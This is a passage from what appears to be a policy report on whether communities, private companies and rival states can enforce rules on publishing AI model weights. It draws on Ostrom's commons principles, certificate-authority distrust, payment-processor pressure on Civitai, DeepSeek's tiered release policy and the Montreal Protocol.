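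Maintenance work can run out, but a dangerous release does not use it up. Developers also share computing power, which is limited because a chip that is training one volunteer's model cannot train another's at the same time. Public trust can run out too, since governments might respond to one disastrous release by restricting every open developer, including the careful ones. A release can also reduce safety, which developers share with everyone else.

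Safety fits Ostrom's theory badly. Suppose a release does total harm *H*, developers as a group bear a share *s* of it, and the release is worth *G* to them. A selfish group would want to stop it only if

*sH* > *G*

On a canal, the share of the harm that falls on the community, *s*, is close to 1, because the other farmers lose nearly all the water that a thief takes. Suppose instead that a model release does total harm *H* = 100, that developers bear a share *s* = 0.05 of it, and that they gain *G* = 10. Developers lose 5 and gain 10, so even a perfectly united community of developers would let the release go ahead, though the world as a whole would be 90 worse off.

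Fear of a backlash can change the result. If developers expect new restrictions that would cost them *R*, they want to stop the release when *sH* + *R* > *G*. With *R* = 6, the left side is 11 and the release is no longer worth it. But governments have to connect the harm to an open model before they react, and a company that expects to make its money sooner will not worry much. (Many developers also care about strangers, which this calculation leaves out.)

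Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, an essay on who should govern AI, argues that the most important feature of Ostrom's successes was that the people who made the rules used the resource and bore the consequences. It therefore proposes that professions govern AI in their own fields, as oncologists would in cancer medicine. Oncologists see what a tool does to their patients, while the company that trained the underlying model usually does not.

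### The eight principles in two groups

The verdicts in this table are judgements, and the evidence for them follows.

| Principle | Companies that train leading models | People who modify published models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Mostly holds | Fails |
| 2. Suitable rules and fair shares of the work | Fails | Partly holds |
| 3. A say in the rules | Partly holds | Holds within some projects |
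| 4. Accountable monitors | Partly holds | Mostly fails |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Fails | Mostly fails |
| 6. Cheap settlement of disputes | Fails | Partly holds |
| 7. Freedom to make their own rules | Mostly holds | Holds |
| 8. Small units within bigger ones | Partly holds | Partly holds |

The leading companies are easy to list because few firms have the money and computing power to be among them. According to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, industry developed nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, and only a small number of firms could build frontier systems. Nobody could list everyone who modifies models, because anyone can download a file and start.

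Developers of open models don't benefit in proportion to what they contribute. Valencia's farmers paid more if they received more water. But a company that removes a dangerous ability from its model may lose customers, while competitors that do nothing enjoy the same gain in safety. Garrido-Merchán sees a similar imbalance in shared software and test sets, where the richest companies benefit most and contribute least to the upkeep. Volunteers often share their improvements but aren't obliged to.

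Each leading company writes its own release policy, and some sign joint promises such as the White House accord. No common body decides which models are too dangerous to publish. Contributors to a volunteer project can often influence its rules, but they can't influence whether Z.ai publishes its next model. The people a release might harm usually have no say in what the companies or the volunteer projects decide.

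Openness makes a model easier to monitor after release, since anyone can download and test it, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Before release, outsiders see only what the company shows them. Garrido-Merchán cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. Developers scored lowest on disclosing the data, labour and computing behind their models.

Modified models are too numerous to check one by one. Hugging Face hosted more than a million open models by early 2025, according to Osborne. But in a 2024 paper, he and two co-authors found that over 70 per cent of the site's models had no downloads, while 1 per cent accounted for 99 per cent of all downloads. At those proportions, checking the 10,000 most downloaded of a million models would cover nearly all downloads. That would catch a flaw in a popular model but miss a modified copy that a few criminals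 kept to themselves. Osborne and his co-authors also found that 89 per cent of developers were isolated from the site's network of collaborators, so most have no colleagues there who might notice what they are doing.

Farmers who quarrel over a canal have to settle because they still need the same water, but developers who quarrel over an open model can each take a copy and carry on separately, which programmers call forking. Forking ends many arguments easily, but it also means that a project cannot bind a member who disagrees about safety. The leading companies can take commercial disputes to court, but they have no quick way to settle whether a model is too dangerous to publish.

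Governments mostly let open developers organise themselves. The EU partly exempts many of them from its AI Act, and China has promised nearly automatic licences for open releases. The largest companies have less freedom. Anthropic, for example, had to switch off two closed models in June 2026. But even where developers are free to form a group and make rules, the group has no authority over a company that never joined.

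Open-source software does have smaller units inside larger ones. Individual projects often belong to foundations, and standards bodies work across them. Osborne's thesis examines 43 pieces of AI software that companies donated to the Linux Foundation. It also examines three projects, including the training software PyTorch, on which companies work together even though some are competitors. Rivals can cooperate on tools that make all of them more productive, but a rule against publishing is harder to agree on because a company would have to give up an advantage.

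### How developed are AI's commons?

Linåker and Runeson noted in *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (2022) that researchers had done little to apply Ostrom's principles to digital resources. Garrido-Merchán tries to apply them to the whole of AI, which he divides into five layers that people might hold in common: data, computing, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. He pairs each layer with each of the eight principles, which gives 40 combinations, such as monitoring of computing or boundaries for data. He rates how developed existing institutions are in each combination on a four-point scale from nascent to mature.

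The ratings come from his own reading of published research, and he calls the result "a map, not a measurement", so small differences between combinations mean little. The data layer came out as the most evenly developed, partly because trusts and cooperatives already give people legal ways to manage data together.

Graduated sanctions were the least developed of the eight functions, and energy was the least developed layer. Most AI communities can expel a member but have few milder penalties. For instance, hospitals that jointly train a model without sharing patients' records can only exclude a member that sends corrupted updates. Garrido-Merchán suggests that communities could develop better penalties from reputation systems, records of who contributes what, and licences that require users to give something back.

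Such penalties could work for poor documentation, skipped tests or late incident reports, where an offender has time to improve. They suit publication itself much less, because a single dangerous release, like a broken dike in Shiwa, could do irreparable damage.

The clearest example of an open-weight collaboration in the paper is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience, an open group of researchers, trained it on a public supercomputer and released it in 2022 under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. Garrido-Merchán rates such collaborations highly for boundaries, collective choice and monitoring. But BLOOM is evidence that a group can build and share a model together, not that its members could have stopped a colleague from publishing something dangerous.

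He also argues that a commons is fragile if it covers only one layer, because someone else can take control of another. A community that governs its weights well may still depend on rented chips. That dependence helps enforcement, though, because the owner of the chips can refuse to rent to a community that ignores a safety rule.

### Three communities in practice

Lozano Paredes (2025), in *Governing the Ungovernable*, summarises his study of three AI communities through Ostrom's principles:

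- Prime Intellect, the start-up behind INTELLECT-1, writes many of its rules into smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain. Software checks contributions, and people who hold the project's tokens vote on decisions, with more votes for those who hold more.
- EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. It has no formal membership or constitution and relies on shared norms. Its members do their research in public, so anyone can point out an error.
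- Hugging Face combines company rules on content with moderation and documentation by its users, whose discussions can in turn influence company policy.

At a conference, he concluded that private, decentralised governance can complement or even replace state regulation. In the same summary, he calls that conclusion incomplete and says the three communities "aren't solving the governance problem". His examples support the second judgement better. They show people coordinating work, checking its quality and agreeing on norms, but he describes no case in which a community stopped a member from releasing a model.

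EleutherAI's founders came together partly because OpenAI had kept GPT-3 closed, and they set out to reproduce such models in the open. Such a community might even criticize a member who wanted to withhold a model more than one who published it. Prime Intellect's voters have a financial stake in its success, which could make them reluctant to block a promising release. Garrido-Merchán adds that voting by tokens can give control to the richest holders, and that few people tend to take part.

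Norms can be enough when mistakes are reversible. Linåker and Runeson cite a study that found Wikipedia's governance is based on social norms that its community developed over time. But Wikipedia editors can undo vandalism in seconds, so the community can let almost anyone edit.

### One centre or many?

Ostrom's idea of many independent centres has plenty of supporters in AI policy. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) calls attempts to consolidate international governance premature because AI changes too quickly and raises too many different issues for one institution. Overlapping efforts serve as experiments, some of which will fail, and let work continue elsewhere if one forum stalls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* treats incompatible national rules as a reality to which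 companies must adapt.

Komaitis (2026) makes a more concrete proposal in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, a reply to the Finnish and Norwegian appeal of September 2026. He supports the appeal's call for testing before release but doubts that a new international institution is the right way to begin.

His model is the way organisations respond to attacks on the internet. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that spread by itself, disrupted large parts of the network, and the response was chaotic. A coordination centre followed, but it never became a world authority. Companies, governments and universities set up their own response teams, which since 1990 have exchanged information through the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). For AI, Komaitis wants something similar:

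1. Countries or regions build their own evaluation institutes, which know the local languages and how people there use AI.
2. The institutes adopt common standards, so that a test in London can be compared with one in Nairobi.
3. An accreditation system shows which institutes can handle frontier models securely.
4. Accredited institutes get controlled access to those models.
5. They share methods, vulnerabilities and incident reports across borders.

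An Atlantic Council article, written after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, proposes a similar federation of institutes. Both proposals would make it harder for a company to be the only judge of its own model.

But the comparison with internet security has limits. Response teams share warnings because they all want the network to work, whereas developers have a reason to withhold bad test results, which can stop a launch. Komaitis himself notes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, so a few companies can decide whether evaluators see a closed model before release. Engineers could also add security and privacy protections to the internet later, as Kerry and his colleagues acknowledge, but nobody can do that to published weights.

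The main arguments for a central body concern power and cost. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) found from earlier international regimes that separate treaties can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged countries to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and states took nearly three decades to agree on a correction. Attending many separate forums also costs more, which mainly excludes poorer countries and civil-society groups. A strong institution can influence other agreements, as when negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with WTO rules.

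But Cihon and his colleagues also found serious drawbacks. Centralised governance can be slow to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, while open-weight models now catch up with closed ones in about half a year. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, though in a fragmented system powerful companies can afford to send people to every meeting. And it must choose between strict rules and wide membership. They concluded that whether a central body would be better than fragmentation depends on how well it is designed. They expected fragmentation to continue for now, and wanted someone to monitor whether the separate institutions were organising themselves.

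Six years later, governments coordinate better on testing than on rules. The British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3 together. But the White House accord, the EU's AI Act and China's WAICO have different members and aims, and they share no procedure for deciding which models developers may publish.

Cosmos Institute cites Ostrom's work on climate change as a reason not to wait for a single set of AI rules. The analogy is weaker for dangerous releases. Every city that cuts its emissions helps a little, whatever the others do, but one developer can supply a dangerous model to the whole world. Suppose each of 12 developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of publishing one this year. The chance that at least one does is

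1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46, or 46 per cent

If six of them adopt a rule that works perfectly, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. Partial coverage is therefore well worthwhile when everyone is merely careless, but if one developer outside the rule is determined to publish, perfect restraint by the other 11 only delays publication.

The essay partly accepts this by making an exception for the security of frontier weights and for thresholds on certain dangerous capabilities, which it says need coordination by states. That division seems right, because many institutes can test models and learn from each other's mistakes, but a limit on publication has to cover every developer able to exceed it.

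### Do information networks enforce anything?

A network of evaluation institutes can detect a breach, and with common standards it could help decide whether one took place. But it does not by itself withhold anything from a developer that breaks the rules. The tasks Komaitis gives the institutes include testing models, investigating incidents and challenging companies' claims, and a developer can ignore the results of all three. The Atlantic Council article proposes no penalties. In the condition *pL* > *g*, such a network raises *p*, the chance of detection, but leaves the loss *L* at zero.

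Information can still make a rule hold if someone else imposes a loss for breaking it. In the earlier example, *L* was 16 and *g* was 10. If better testing raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.7, the expected loss rises from 8 to 11.2, which exceeds *g*, so the rule now holds. ICAO's red flag worked on Thailand in much the same way, because Thai airlines could lose business abroad as a result of the finding.

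Cosmos Institute suggests who might act on such findings in AI. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use unsafe tools, an insurer could charge doctors more for ignoring professional norms, and public buyers could reject a product. These penalties would worry a company that sells to hospitals but would not affect a hacker who had downloaded the same model.

A network could also expel members and stop sending them warnings. That may be enough to make members keep each other's secrets, but early warnings are probably worth much less to a developer than a successful launch.

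The closed laboratory is the easiest of the three test cases for these networks to influence. It has few competitors, its customers can act on a bad evaluation, and it can withdraw or repair a model after release. The open-weight laboratory faces similar pressure, but only a test before publication could change what it releases. It is also more vulnerable to a political backlash, because its strategy depends on governments tolerating open releases.

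Scattered developers of an open model can enforce their own technical standards by rejecting bad contributions. But *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (2026) argues that every major framework for governing AI assumes an identifiable developer or operator who can be held responsible, and that decentralised AI may have none. Ostrom's villagers knew who belonged to the community, and an expelled farmer lost his water, but a contributor who leaves an open project or is expelled from it keeps a copy of the weights.

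## How well do private companies and associations enforce rules on AI releases?

Private companies can enforce rules very effectively when they control something that a rule-breaker's customers use every day. Browser makers, for example, have driven two large firms out of the business of certifying websites. In AI, model-sharing sites and payment card companies have some of the same power, but the best-known cases concern offensive text and sexual images. None of these companies can take back weights that have already been published.

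### A judge without police

A merchant who sold bad cloth at a medieval trade fair could be in another country before the buyer noticed. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked how a private judge with no police could make such a merchant pay. Their answer is a mathematical model, inspired by the fairs of Champagne in France, in which the judge keeps a record of merchants who owe damages. Each deal goes like this:

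1. Both traders pay the judge a small fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. If either has one, or if either didn't ask, they do no honest business. Otherwise they trade.
3. A trader whose partner cheats him can pay to bring a complaint, but only if he asked about the partner first.
4. The judge decides the complaint and can award damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. If he refuses, the judge tells everyone who asks about him later.

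Nobody forces the traders to do any of this. A trader asks about his partner before dealing because he can't complain later unless he has asked, and a partner who knows he can't complain will cheat him. Traders avoid people with unpaid judgments because those people have already lost their future trade and so have no reason to be honest. A victim complains because the damages are worth more than the complaint costs. The cheat pays because he would lose all his later business if he refused.

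The damages have to be high enough to deter cheating and low enough for a cheat to pay them. Suppose honest trade earns each side 1, cheating an honest partner earns *a*, asking the judge costs *Q*, and paying the damages costs the cheat *F*. With the discount factor *d* from the earlier condition, the system works only if

*a* − 1 ≤ *F* ≤ (1 − *Q*) × *d*/(1 − *d*)

If *a* = 3, *Q* = 0.25 and *d* = 0.8, a cheater gains 2 and future trade is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3. Any damages between 2 and 3 work if they also cover the victim's costs. If *d* falls to 0.6, future trade is worth only about 1.1, which is less than the gain from cheating, so no award works.

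The model also largely solves the second-order problem, which is that people are reluctant to spend time and money on punishing others. Each trader has his own reason to want the right to complain to the judge, and to get it he has to pay the judge and check his partner's record.

The real fairs relied much more on the state. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that public courts enforced the merchants' contracts. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts and appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. The counts also used exclusion. When men from Piacenza robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–43, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants unless the victims were compensated. The fairs are therefore poor evidence that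 private judges can replace a state, though the model is still a useful guide to what a private system would need.

### How browser makers remove a certificate firm

The web has something close to the judge's record, and browsers check it automatically. When someone opens a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a digital proof that it belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. Each browser has a list of authorities its maker trusts, and if a certificate comes from anyone else, the browser shows a warning that scares many visitors away.

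Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on minimum rules in an association called the CA/Browser Forum. The Forum doesn't punish anyone, so each browser maker decides which authorities to trust. Breaches are fairly easy to find because authorities record their certificates in public logs, which outsiders search for mistakes.

Entrust, an American security company and established certificate authority, issued thousands of certificates in 2024 that broke the technical rules, and was slow to cancel them. On 27 June Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. *Chrome’s Entrust Certificate Distrust*, a blog post that quotes the announcement, gives the reason as six years of "compliance failures" and "unmet improvement commitments".

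Google first planned for Chrome to stop trusting new Entrust certificates on 1 November, then moved the date to 12 November, according to its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024). Apple and Mozilla followed, and DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust, lists the last acceptable dates for new certificates as 11 November for Chrome, 15 November for Apple and 30 November for Mozilla. Older certificates kept working until they expired, which gave Entrust's customers time to find another supplier.

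Entrust did not really contest the decision. Its chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), called it disappointing in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* but added, "We understand what led us here." According to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*, he assured customers that the events had "no security implications". A week later, in *Restoring Trust*, he promised to work towards a return to Chrome's list. But in January 2025, about seven months after Google's announcement, Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

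In 2017, Google and Mozilla decided to phase out Symantec's certificates even though it was one of the biggest certificate authorities. Symantec sold the business to DigiCert that year for about $950 million.

Outcasting is most effective when browsers exclude certificate authorities. Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft run the main lists of trusted authorities, and Chrome accounts for roughly two-thirds of browsing. An authority that Chrome stops trusting has almost nothing left to sell. Exclusion also does little harm to the browser maker, since websites can buy the same product from another authority.

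Browser users want this protection because they don't want to type a password into a fake bank website. Someone who runs a downloaded model wants it to work. If a software company built in a list of approved models, users who disliked it would switch to a program without one. For AI, private enforcers therefore have to act earlier, when people look for a model, pay for it or agree to its terms.

### What model-sharing sites refuse

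Hugging Face has rules on what its users may upload, and its staff can restrict or delete a model that breaks them. It also lets developers gate their files, so that visitors must log in, accept the developer's terms and share contact details to get access. The developer can also choose to approve each request by hand. Garrido-Merchán treats gating as a separate means of enforcement, alongside licences and social norms.

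When a developer requires approval to download a model's weights, it controls only who gets them directly from the developer. In February 2023 Meta offered its original LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on the message board 4chan, where people could copy them without Meta's approval.

Hugging Face has removed models, though seldom in cases that attracted much attention. In June 2022 a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on one of 4chan's most abusive boards. Hugging Face restricted access and then blocked downloads, but people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and copies remained available elsewhere.

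Developers also delete their own models. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, people discovered after the release of the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 that it could generate child sexual abuse material. The start-up Runway deleted its files from the model's main Hugging Face page in August 2024, almost two years after publishing them, but copies still circulate.

Neither case concerned hacking or weapons. Those are harder for a site to judge than offensive text, because measuring a model's ability to attack a network takes specialists and a lot of computing. The site could instead refuse to list very large models until somebody had published safety test results. That would be a big change, since the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6 per cent (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to the Bulgarian news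 site Actualno. Developers would probably start publishing results if Hugging Face insisted, since testing costs little compared with training, but they could also move to a site without that rule.

### Card companies and Civitai

Payment firms have changed an AI site's rules more visibly than any evaluator has. On Civitai, people share models that generate images, many of them small add-ons that let a larger model generate images of one person. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people. Most were on Civitai, and 96 per cent depicted women. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022, and many were meant for making sexual images without the person's consent.

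Civitai tightened its rules on sexual content in April 2025 because its card processors demanded it. In May it lost card payments anyway and directed customers to alternatives such as cryptocurrency. Later that month it banned all models of real people, citing new laws and its payment partners.

Users had begun copying the models before the ban took effect. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that they had moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, about one in seven if the count of 35,000 is roughly right. The true share could be much higher, because users may have moved others to places the reporters didn't find. The ban still broke up the largest collection, with its search tools and sample pictures, which probably put off people who were only curious.

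Card companies had this power because there are only a few large card networks and Civitai needed income to cover its costs. They used it to avoid legal trouble and bad publicity, and a model that is good at hacking may not cause them either. They also have little power over free downloads. If a card company stopped serving DeepSeek, it could hurt DeepSeek's paid service, but anyone could still download the weights.

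### Licences that people ignore

A model licence, the private terms on which a developer lets others use its weights, can forbid particular uses. Meta's Llama licence requires the largest companies to ask permission and bans military use, among others. Other developers set almost no conditions. For example, DeepSeek released its R1 model under the permissive MIT licence in January 2025, as Inc. Russia notes.

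Developers rarely learn who is breaking their terms, and they can do little when they find out. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military use. Meta said this use was unauthorised, but it could not switch off the researchers' copy.

Private companies and developers do enforce some rules. After the LLaMA leak, Meta sent copyright notices to get websites to remove copies of the model and a tool for downloading it. In 2024 two Stanford students withdrew a model called Llama3-V and apologised after Chinese developers showed that it closely copied theirs. Public embarrassment settled that dispute within days, without a court. Such embarrassment works best on people who publish under their own names and care about their careers.

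Licences for AI model weights have a weaker legal basis than licences for ordinary software. An American appeals court ruled in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that a programmer could sue for copyright infringement when someone broke the conditions of an open-source licence. But copyright protects what people create, and a training program calculates a model's weights, so a court might decide that nobody owns copyright in them. The licence would then be only a contract, and someone who got the files from a friend may never have agreed to it.

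Restrictions also get lost when people build on a model. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt and colleagues traced licences across 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, and 140,000 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 35.5 per cent of the cases where a project used a model, the project's own licence dropped restrictive terms. A project can drop the terms without misusing the model, and many programmers probably never read them. But the next person to use the software sees a permissive licence and has no reason to suspect that the model came with conditions.

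### DeepSeek's three tiers

A developer has much more control over a model's weights before it publishes them. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek issued a policy on when it will release weights. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company rates a model separately for each danger, so a model that is average overall but unusually good at hacking can still be placed in the top tier.

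| Tier | The model's ability in one risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes a safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | Level with or above the frontier | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the company's "red lines" |

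DeepSeek tests open-weight candidates without the filters that protect its online service, because people who download the model won't have those filters. It also decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to release its weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that DeepSeek could approve a model for its website and still keep the weights private. If the risk is too high, DeepSeek can delay the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

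A new ethics committee decides whether to release L2 and L3 weights. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the committee must have at least seven members, drawn from teams such as management, security, law and product. The company may invite outside experts when it sees a need, but most of the people who approve its releases are its own employees.

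A model's tier also depends on what other developers have released. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek has a model that scores 70. That model is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot then publishes the weights of a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 even though it has not changed. This is somewhat reasonable, because releasing a weaker model adds little danger once everyone can download a stronger one. But it also lets the least careful developer partly set the standard for the others.

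The strictest condition may rarely apply. Open-weight models are about half a year behind the best closed models, so DeepSeek's best models will usually fall into L2 unless the company catches up in a particular area.

If DeepSeek broke its promise, outsiders might not find out. It only has to record the safety margin for an L3 model internally, and the red lines depend mainly on expert judgement. Testers could examine the published model and object, but too late to stop its release. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. China's proposed export bans might penalise the release of some attack tools, but that would be enforcement by the state.

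DeepSeek has let outsiders check some of its work. It commissioned and paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no right to change the findings. Those are good terms, but the assessment came out in late November, more than three months after this version was finished if the "0813" in the model's name is a date. The arrangement would be much more useful if DeepSeek had to wait for the results before releasing a model.

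### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having independent evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). These evaluators could notice a problem months before a model's release, but their power to act on it depends on their contracts. Customers and governments can react if the evaluators may publish what they find. A company that can keep the findings secret or dismiss the evaluators leaves them with little power beyond persuasion.

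The White House accord of the same month adds little to this. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord calls for a board committee at each company, as well as internal controls and outside auditors, and that President Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. A signatory that ignores the accord may face embarrassment and the president's anger. That could matter to a company with government contracts, but a penalty that depends on one politician's reaction is hard to predict and easy to lobby against.

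Companies' record on earlier promises is mixed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the commitments they made between July 2023 and July 2024. The average was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. On protecting model weights against theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores rest on what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they said, but outsiders can't hold a company to a promise if they can't see whether it has kept it.

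A company can also withdraw a promise. Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and removed the pledge from its principles in February 2025. Some employees and campaigners protested, but Google kept its customers.

Laboratories sometimes delay training for safety. 刘's article reports that OpenAI paused training of internal models to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. Fear of an accident, regulation or losing staff may explain these delays just as well as any promise does. All of these motives could weaken if a competitor were about to take the lead.

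The law can make a voluntary promise more binding. A 2025 California law requires developers to publish a safety framework if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If these developers don't follow their framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The fine is small for companies of that size, but an official investigation could force them to hand over documents. Developers with less revenue that train such models must still publish basic information about them and report serious safety incidents. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached that level of computing by October 2026.

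### Would a joint boycott be legal?

If the leading laboratories agreed to shut out a reckless competitor, they might break competition law. A guild of American dress designers tried a similar boycott in the 1930s. It refused to supply shops that sold copies of its members' designs, and it ran its own inspections and tribunals. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled against the guild and called it "in reality an extra-governmental agency".

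If AI laboratories agreed to delay their releases, a safety argument might not be enough to defend the agreement in court. American engineers banned competitive bidding among themselves on the ground that cheap work endangered the public. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

The risk is smaller than these cases suggest. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that expelling a member from a purchasing cooperative is not always automatically illegal. Companies can also act separately, as the browser makers did with Entrust, each publishing its own reasons and setting its own date. And governments can authorise cooperation. The US Defense Production Act offers some protection from competition law to companies that join a government-approved voluntary agreement, though the arrangement is then no longer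 purely private.

### Power without an appeal

Private enforcement can also shut out harmless developers. In July 2025 the games site itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including many legal ones, after a campaign group complained to payment companies. Mastercard said it had not demanded this. Valve, which had removed some titles from its own, larger games store, said payment processors had pointed to Mastercard's rules. The developers lost sales and had nobody to appeal to.

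Milgrom and his colleagues saw a similar danger in their model, where the judge could threaten to damage an honest trader's reputation unless the trader paid a bribe. They found that the system could survive some of these threats, but did not claim to have covered them all. Commercial motives can also distort decisions. Google runs its own certificate authority, so it stood to gain when Entrust left the market.

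Good procedure reduces the danger. Google relied on public incident reports and gave customers more than four months' notice, and two other browser makers reached the same conclusion. A model-sharing site could similarly publish its reasons and let developers respond. It might have to restrict access during the dispute, because removing a dangerous model after four months would achieve very little.

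Both the objection and the enforcement are weaker when customers can go elsewhere. Civitai's users could keep their models because Hugging Face existed. If every large site had followed the same rule, the ban would have worked better, but a mistaken ban would also have been much harder to escape.

### Developers within reach

Closed laboratories are the easiest for private companies to influence because they need cloud providers, card payment companies and business customers, any of which can leave. But the cloud companies best placed to punish these laboratories may not want to, because they would lose money. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

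An open-weight laboratory can host its files itself if Hugging Face refuses them, and free downloads need no card payments. The laboratory's own release policy can prevent a dangerous release if the company follows it. Customers could strengthen such a policy by refusing to buy the company's paid services if it released a model without testing it.

Private companies can enforce rules on some scattered groups. Civitai's hobbyists had no head office, but they relied on a site that had to take payments, and they lost their main meeting place when its card processors objected. This pressure doesn't work on volunteers who share files directly with one another, because they don't depend on a site or a card company.

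## What would make rival states keep to a joint rule on AI releases?

Rival states will probably keep to a joint rule on AI releases only if each can check that the others are keeping it and would lose more than it gains by leaving. States have kept to treaties this way before, including one that every country has joined. Most treaties still do some good when there are a few hold-outs, meaning states or developers that stay outside the rule. But one hold-out could defeat a rule on releases, because once a developer publishes a dangerous model, anyone can get it, including people in the countries that kept the rule.

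### The weakest link

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this kind of problem in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a circular island divided into wedge-shaped plots, where each owner builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so one careless owner can undo everyone else's work.

Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies the idea to smallpox. As long as the virus was spreading in one country, the others had to keep vaccinating. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Barrett argues that states can often solve such problems, because each state gains by doing its part if it believes the others will do theirs. Rich countries also have good reason to pay for the poorest to do their part, and no country benefited from keeping smallpox.

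A developer, however, may gain a great deal by being the only one to publish, because its model then attracts the most users. Barrett puts bans on nuclear testing in a separate class of problems that require mutual restraint, where each party is tempted to break the rule while the others keep it. A rule on AI releases creates the same temptation and, like the sea wall, can fail because of a single party.

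In the earlier example, each of 12 developers had an independent 5 per cent chance of publishing a dangerous model in a year. With ten such developers, the chance that all of them keep the rule is

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, or 60 per cent

The result depends heavily on the number of developers:

| Developers able to break the rule | Chance that all comply if each is 95% reliable | Reliability each needs for a 90% chance that all comply |
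|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 96.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 36% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 8% | 99.8% |

The number of capable developers will probably grow, because better algorithms and chips let smaller organisations reach a given level of ability. The chance that every developer complies falls as their number grows and as time passes. If each of ten developers has an independent 95 per cent chance of complying in any given year, the chance that all ten comply for three years is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent.

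Real developers don't decide independently. If they broke the rule only when the whole agreement collapsed, they would all break it together, and the chance of full compliance would be 95 per cent. At the other extreme, the first breach might remove the reward for a second, so that no more than one developer ever broke the rule. The chance of full compliance would then be 1 − 10 × 0.05, or 50 per cent.

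Governments can make developers' decisions less independent. If two governments controlled all ten laboratories, and each made its own comply with probability 0.95, the rule would hold with probability 0.95², or about 90 per cent. This is the main attraction of an agreement between the United States and China. But such an agreement would not cover Mistral in France, and if either government withdrew, all its laboratories would become free to publish at the same time.

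### How the ozone treaty brought in hold-outs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade with countries that did not join it. From 1990 its members stopped buying ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they stopped selling to them. They also banned imports of refrigerators and other products that contained the chemicals. A factory that moved to a non-member country to escape the protocol's limits would therefore have lost most of its customers. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the limits.

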